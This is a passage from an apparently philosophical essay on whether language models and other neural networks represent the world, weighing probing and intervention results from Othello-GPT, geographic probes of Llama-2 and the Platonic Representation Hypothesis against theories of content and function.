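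They suggest that a probe's direction could also control an output by coincidence, but this is unlikely to explain the Othello-GPT results. The researchers who found the carried 1 trained their translation to produce the right changes in the answers, whereas Nanda and colleagues trained their probe only to read the board. Its directions still changed the predicted moves correctly. A coincidence would have to recur on square after square and produce legal moves each time.

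### What the edits add to a causal explanation

Every edit and swap is an intervention in Woodward's sense. As with the monkeys' MT cells, one could describe the results as causes and effects without mentioning representation.

The board seems special because it lets a short description explain so much. Someone who knows the rules of Othello and which direction corresponds to each square can predict the effect of an edit that nobody has tried. Without referring to the board, they would need a long list of patterns and their effects. This fits Geiger and colleagues' view that a good explanation should extend to new cases.

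But ordinary causal systems can also follow a compact rule. If biologists edit an RNA molecule, they can use the genetic code to predict the new order of amino acids, even if that order has never existed before. Systematic effects therefore don't distinguish Othello-GPT's state from an RNA copy.

One difference is that the network's state can take the place of the board, as the groove in Ramsey's toy car took the place of the road. Othello-GPT keeps a state for each square, updates it after each move, and uses these states to find legal moves, roughly as a player uses the discs. If Ramsey accepts the groove as a representation, it is hard to see why he should reject the network's board. The late-game shortcuts and Vafa's results suggest that the network relies on its board less consistently than the car relies on its groove.

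The other difference is that the network can fail at predicting legal moves, and a mismatch between its state and the actual board can explain the failure. We have to know what training rewarded to call the result a failure, and we have to compare the state with the game to call it mistaken. We can't learn either of these things by intervening on the network's activity. Someone who denies that the state has content could accept every result from Li's and Nanda's edits, and say that we are describing a causal mechanism in terms of the task we gave it.

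Othello is also an unusually favourable case because the list of moves determines exactly where every disc is, whereas a language model's training text does not determine where a city is in the same way.

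## Place names in language models: whether a state represents the world or the text

Everything a language model learns about Tokyo, including its location, comes from how people write about it. During *pre-training*, the model learns to predict the next *token*, a word or part of a word, in an enormous amount of text.

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tried to extract a map from Llama-2, Meta's family of language models. They ran the names of 39,585 cities, lakes, buildings and other places through the models and recorded the activity at the last token of each name. They then trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from this activity, and tested them on names the probes had not been trained on.

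The predictions were scored with R², which is 1 if they are perfect and 0 if they are no better than always guessing the average. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, scored 0.91. A nonlinear probe reached only 0.93, so the information was already in a form that a linear probe could read. Probes also predicted the year historical figures died (0.84), but did badly with places inside New York City (0.36).

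### A map or a list of countries

Gurnee and Tegmark saw that a probe could predict places' coordinates well even if the model did not encode them. Suppose the model encodes only which country a place is in. The probe is trained on true coordinates, so it could learn the average latitude and longitude of places in Japan and assign them to every Japanese place. The coordinates would then come from the probe's training data rather than from the model.

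To test whether the model itself encodes location, Gurnee and Tegmark left one country at a time out of the probe's training. For each place in that country, they calculated the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own prediction was. For the largest model, the average share rose from 7 percent to 16 percent when a place's country was left out, while random guessing would give 50 percent. The probes tended to place the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence that the model encodes location.

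Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, predicted the coordinates of places from their countries alone. Giving each place the average coordinates of its true country produced an R² of about 0.96, better than Llama-2. Barenholtz also tried *static word vectors*, fixed lists of numbers computed from which words occur near each other, much like the lists in Isaac's theory. Averaging the vectors of the words in a place's name gave an R² between 0.50 and 0.59. Vectors for whole Wikipedia entries, which do not confuse places that share a name, reached 0.79. On the same places, the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 scored about 0.90, with a typical error of 760 km, compared with 2,450 km for static vectors.

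The word vectors show where some of this information comes from. Names of places further east have vectors closer to British spellings such as "learnt", while names of places further west are closer to words like "ucla" and "purdue". A probe can use these words to estimate a place's longitude, even though none of them states one.

Llama-2 seems to encode more than which country a place is in. When Barenholtz removed everything in its activity that could linearly predict the country, a new probe still ordered places within countries moderately well, with correlations of about 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. Static vectors accounted for only part of this ordering. But when Barenholtz left a whole continent out of the probe's training, every method did worse than guessing the average. The largest model in these comparisons had 7 billion parameters, and larger models may encode finer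 geography.

### Whether models use the coordinates

A successful probe does not show that the model uses the information the probe finds, so Gurnee and Tegmark also looked for single units whose connections pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe. Setting one such unit to zero made the model worse at predicting "Europe" after phrases like "one of the oldest cities in". Fixing a similar unit for time at different values changed the decade the model gave for a song, a film and a book. These units clearly affect some predictions about places and dates, but this is weaker evidence than that from the Othello edits, which changed the colour of a disc and shifted the network's predictions to the moves that were legal on the altered board.

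Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, describes a closer test that Chen and colleagues ran in 2023 on two smaller models. When they shifted a model's activity so that the probe's reading moved away from a city's true coordinates, the model became much worse at identifying the city's country. Shifting it towards the true coordinates helped only slightly, perhaps because the model was already about as accurate as it could be.

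Later results on other kinds of space are mixed. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) reports steering a model's answers about the relative positions of objects. The steering worked in all 300 attempts for "above", "below" and "left", but in 5 of 100 for "behind". *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) reports that a probe read the coordinates of Manhattan's street intersections with an R² of 0.988, against about 0.5 for an untrained network. The paper gives causal evidence for a different spatial feature, a "goal compass", but does not show that the network uses these coordinates.

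### The city and the text about it

Even if a model uses these directions, they might represent something other than places. The model's activity varies from name to name in a way that matches the positions of the places named. It can't track changes in Tokyo's position over time, because Tokyo doesn't move. But the activity is still lawfully linked to the world, because if Tokyo had been much further north, people would have written different things about its winters and neighbours, and training on those texts would have produced a different state.

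The link between the city and the model's state runs entirely through text. If the city moved but every sentence about it stayed the same, training would produce the same model. The text therefore screens off the city from the model's state, as the retinal image screened off the dog. This is the distality problem again, and none of the purely probabilistic theories that Roche and Sober examined solves both this problem and the disjunction problem.

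In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller used a thought experiment to argue that a system cannot learn meaning from text alone. Two English speakers on separate islands exchange messages by telegraph. An octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the speakers. Its replies may look sensible, but it has never connected the signal for "coconut" with a coconut.

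### Whether training gives a state the function of tracking places

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that text can connect a model with the world. They set two main conditions, which they take from mainstream theories of representation:

1. The state carries information about something in the world, possibly through a long chain of causes.
2. A process such as evolution or training selected the state because carrying that information was useful.

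The first condition is easy to meet. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because of what others have said and written. Coelho Mollo and Millière see a language model as one more link in this chain of testimony.

For the second, they appeal mainly to *fine-tuning*, the further training that turns a pre-trained model into a chatbot. In their example, human judges see pairs of answers and choose the more truthful one, and training then makes answers like the chosen ones more likely. States that carry information about the facts help to produce such answers, so training preserves them. These states then have the function of tracking the facts, and can misrepresent them.

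This argument does not apply to the states that Gurnee and Tegmark probed, because they used the base versions of Llama-2, which had only been pre-trained. It also depends on how the judges assess answers. If they all believed that Sydney was the capital of Australia, training would reward "Sydney". As with the frog, we can describe what was selected in more than one way, here as true answers or as answers the judges believe. The first description is more plausible if the judges check an atlas, since the facts then help determine which answer is rewarded.

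Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue that pre-training alone can sometimes be enough. People can describe the same fact in countless ways, so a model can predict text more efficiently by tracking the fact than by memorising the descriptions. Their example is Othello-GPT. In a 2026 post on the Brains Blog, they call this argument more tentative and say it is most plausible in formally constrained domains such as board games. Geography is a harder case because Barenholtz's results suggest that associations between words already provide much of the information about location, which leaves less for a map to add.

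The post also raises the possibility that a model's states have "alien" contents, which match no human concept. The direction that a probe reads as latitude might track some mixture of climate, language and region that helps predict text. The probe would then score well because this mixture correlates closely with latitude, and it would be a mistake to call the content "latitude".

Coelho Mollo and Millière think adding a camera would not settle the matter, because a model could learn to track only patterns in pixels. They see more promise in recent robots whose training links images and movements to success at physical tasks. A reader's comment below the post objects that engineers also tune simple automatic controllers for success, and asks what makes a language model different. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that a heating controller represents temperature, much as Shea might have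 to accept that a bacterium's protein represents sugar. Anyone who finds such attributions absurd will want a further condition on what counts as representation.

### Whether a matching structure is enough

Maps suggest another way to connect a model with the world. A map represents a country partly because distances on the paper correspond to distances on the ground. Similarly, a rat may plan a route using connections in its brain that mirror the layout of the places around it.

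Williams asks whether a *structural correspondence* of this kind could give a text-trained model states about the world. Correspondences are as common as correlations, so a correspondence alone is not enough. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in another galaxy. Williams therefore requires the system to exploit the correspondence, which involves two things.

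First, the system's processing must be sensitive to the relations between its states, not just to each state separately. Williams finds some evidence of this in work by Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick. When a model answers a question about the capital of Poland, certain layers add a vector to its activity, which changes the output from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector when the activity corresponded to China produced "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37 percent of cases, so this mechanism is at most part of how models recall capitals.

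Second, the system's success must depend on how well its internal structure matches the structure in the world. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but most people have not heard and still write "Warsaw". A model that still answers "Warsaw" fails if its task is to name the capital, but succeeds if its task is to predict what people write. Like Coelho Mollo and Millière, Williams uses the model's training to decide which task it has. Pre-training rewards probable text, while fine-tuning can reward true answers.

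A language model might track the world in order to predict text, just as someone paid to guess tomorrow's newspaper forecast might do best by studying the weather. Williams proposes an experiment to test whether a model does this. Texts may pair "Australia" with "Sydney" and "Nigeria" with "Lagos" more often than with the actual capitals. Researchers could adjust a model's internal geometry to fit either the true capitals or the most common pairings, and see which adjustment improves its performance more.

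Chen and colleagues' experiment falls short of this because they varied only the match with real coordinates. They also scored answers against the facts, although they used models trained only to predict text. The proposed experiment would be an advance because it compares the two candidates in cases where they differ. The structural theory still relies on training history to define better performance, so it also faces the questions about function.

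### Whether the content is only about text

A sceptic can accept all these results and still say that the states represent text rather than the world. The direction that seems to encode longitude would then represent something like "words that occur with these other words". If most texts put a town in the wrong country and the model did the same, its state would correctly represent the texts.

The sceptic's answer, that the state represents text, is simple and suits a model that has only been pre-trained. But it does not follow from text being causally closer to the state than places are, because the prompt's tokens and the previous layer's activity are closer still. If the nearest cause always fixed the content, each layer would represent only the previous one. To justify choosing text, the sceptic has to say that the model's task is to predict text. That is also a claim about function,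 so the sceptic disagrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière mainly about what training rewards.

For the base versions of Llama-2, the sceptic's answer seems to me slightly better supported, since training rewarded only prediction and word associations explain much of the probes' success. For a chatbot trained to give true answers, the case that these states represent the world is stronger. It would be stronger still if someone showed that fine-tuning preserved or changed the states because of the facts they carry. Neither Gurnee and Tegmark nor Barenholtz tested this.

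### Whether different models converge on one reality

If models trained only on photographs and models trained only on text organised things in the same way, we might suspect that both had found a structure in the world behind their data. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues propose that neural networks are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name compares photographs and sentences to the shadows seen by the prisoners in Plato's cave. Better models are supposed to recover more of the reality behind them.

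To compare two models, Huh and colleagues used pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. A vision model processes the pictures and a language model processes the captions. For each picture, the researchers find the k other pictures that produce the most similar activity in the vision model, and do the same for its caption in the language model. The score is the average overlap between the two sets of neighbours:

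score = (1/n) Σ |Nᵢ(pictures) ∩ Nᵢ(captions)| / k

Here n is the number of pairs, and Nᵢ is the set of neighbours of item i. Suppose k is 10 and the item is a lighthouse. If two of the ten pictures nearest to the lighthouse picture have captions among the ten nearest to its caption, the lighthouse scores 0.2. The method compares only which items are close together, so it does not require the two networks to have corresponding units.

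Language models that were better at predicting text had more neighbours in common with vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on a range of tasks were more similar to one another. Huh and colleagues suggest that the more tasks a network must perform, the fewer ways of organising its activity will suit them all.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that a model's size can inflate such comparisons in two ways. Models with more units per layer can appear similar by chance on some measures. Models with more layers also offer more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers usually report the best pair. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and repeated the whole comparison many times. This gave a threshold τ that unrelated data would rarely exceed.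 They then rescaled the actual score s:

corrected score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ

For example, a score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25 becomes 0.20.

The correction greatly changed the results for global measures, which compare the similarities among all the items at once. For one of these, *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), the correlation with the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. But the correlation for shared neighbours, the measure that Huh and colleagues mainly relied on, stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models' representations increasingly match in which things are close to each other, but not in how far apart things are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) similarly reports that the match weakens when shared neighbours must also have nearly equal similarities in the two models.

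In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) regard global convergence as an open question. They show that correcting the best score over many pairs of layers can itself remove a trend. When they compared fixed layers instead, the corrected CKA still rose with the size of the language model.

Agreement about neighbours also depends on the number of items compared. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the comparison with up to 15 million pictures and captions. With k still at 10, the score for one pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a small collection, the nearest neighbour of a car may be any other car, but in a large one, the nearest picture in the vision model may show a car from the same angle, while the nearest caption in the language model is about a car of the same make. When Koepke and colleagues increased k with the size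 of the collection, the score stayed stable.

Shi and colleagues reply that the fall in agreement is at least partly an effect of scale, because an item's ten nearest neighbors are closer to it in a larger collection, which makes the test finer. They are right, but this supports Koepke and colleagues' main conclusion. Two models that represent reality in the same way should agree at every level of detail, and these agree mostly about broad categories.

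*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) gives another reason for caution. Language models with random connections had an average CKA of 0.864 with one another, compared with 0.612 for trained models. Networks can therefore be very similar before they learn anything about the world, because they have similar designs.

### Why similarity does not fix content

Landau and Keren (2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that even if future measurements showed complete agreement between a vision model and a language model, this would not establish what either model represents. The measures show that two systems organise their inputs alike, but not why a state in either one has a certain content, or when that state would be mistaken.

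Two copies of the same network are perfectly similar, whatever they have learned. If one has a state that responds to dogs and sometimes to foxes, so does the other, and comparing them cannot show whether the state means "dog" or "dog or fox". Landau and Keren recommend finding out which states affect performance, what later parts of the network do with them, and how they contribute to success and failure. These are also the questions to answer on Shea's account, and they concern each network separately.

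Huh and colleagues could answer that agreement between independent sources is evidence of a common cause. If two witnesses who have never met describe the same accident, it probably happened. But photographs and captions are not very independent. People chose what to photograph and wrote the captions to describe the pictures, so the models may agree partly because both learned from what people notice and how they classify it. And even if the world is the common cause, their agreement shows only that both models carry information about it. Two RNA copies of a gene match because they come from the same gene, but that does not make either copy a representation of it.
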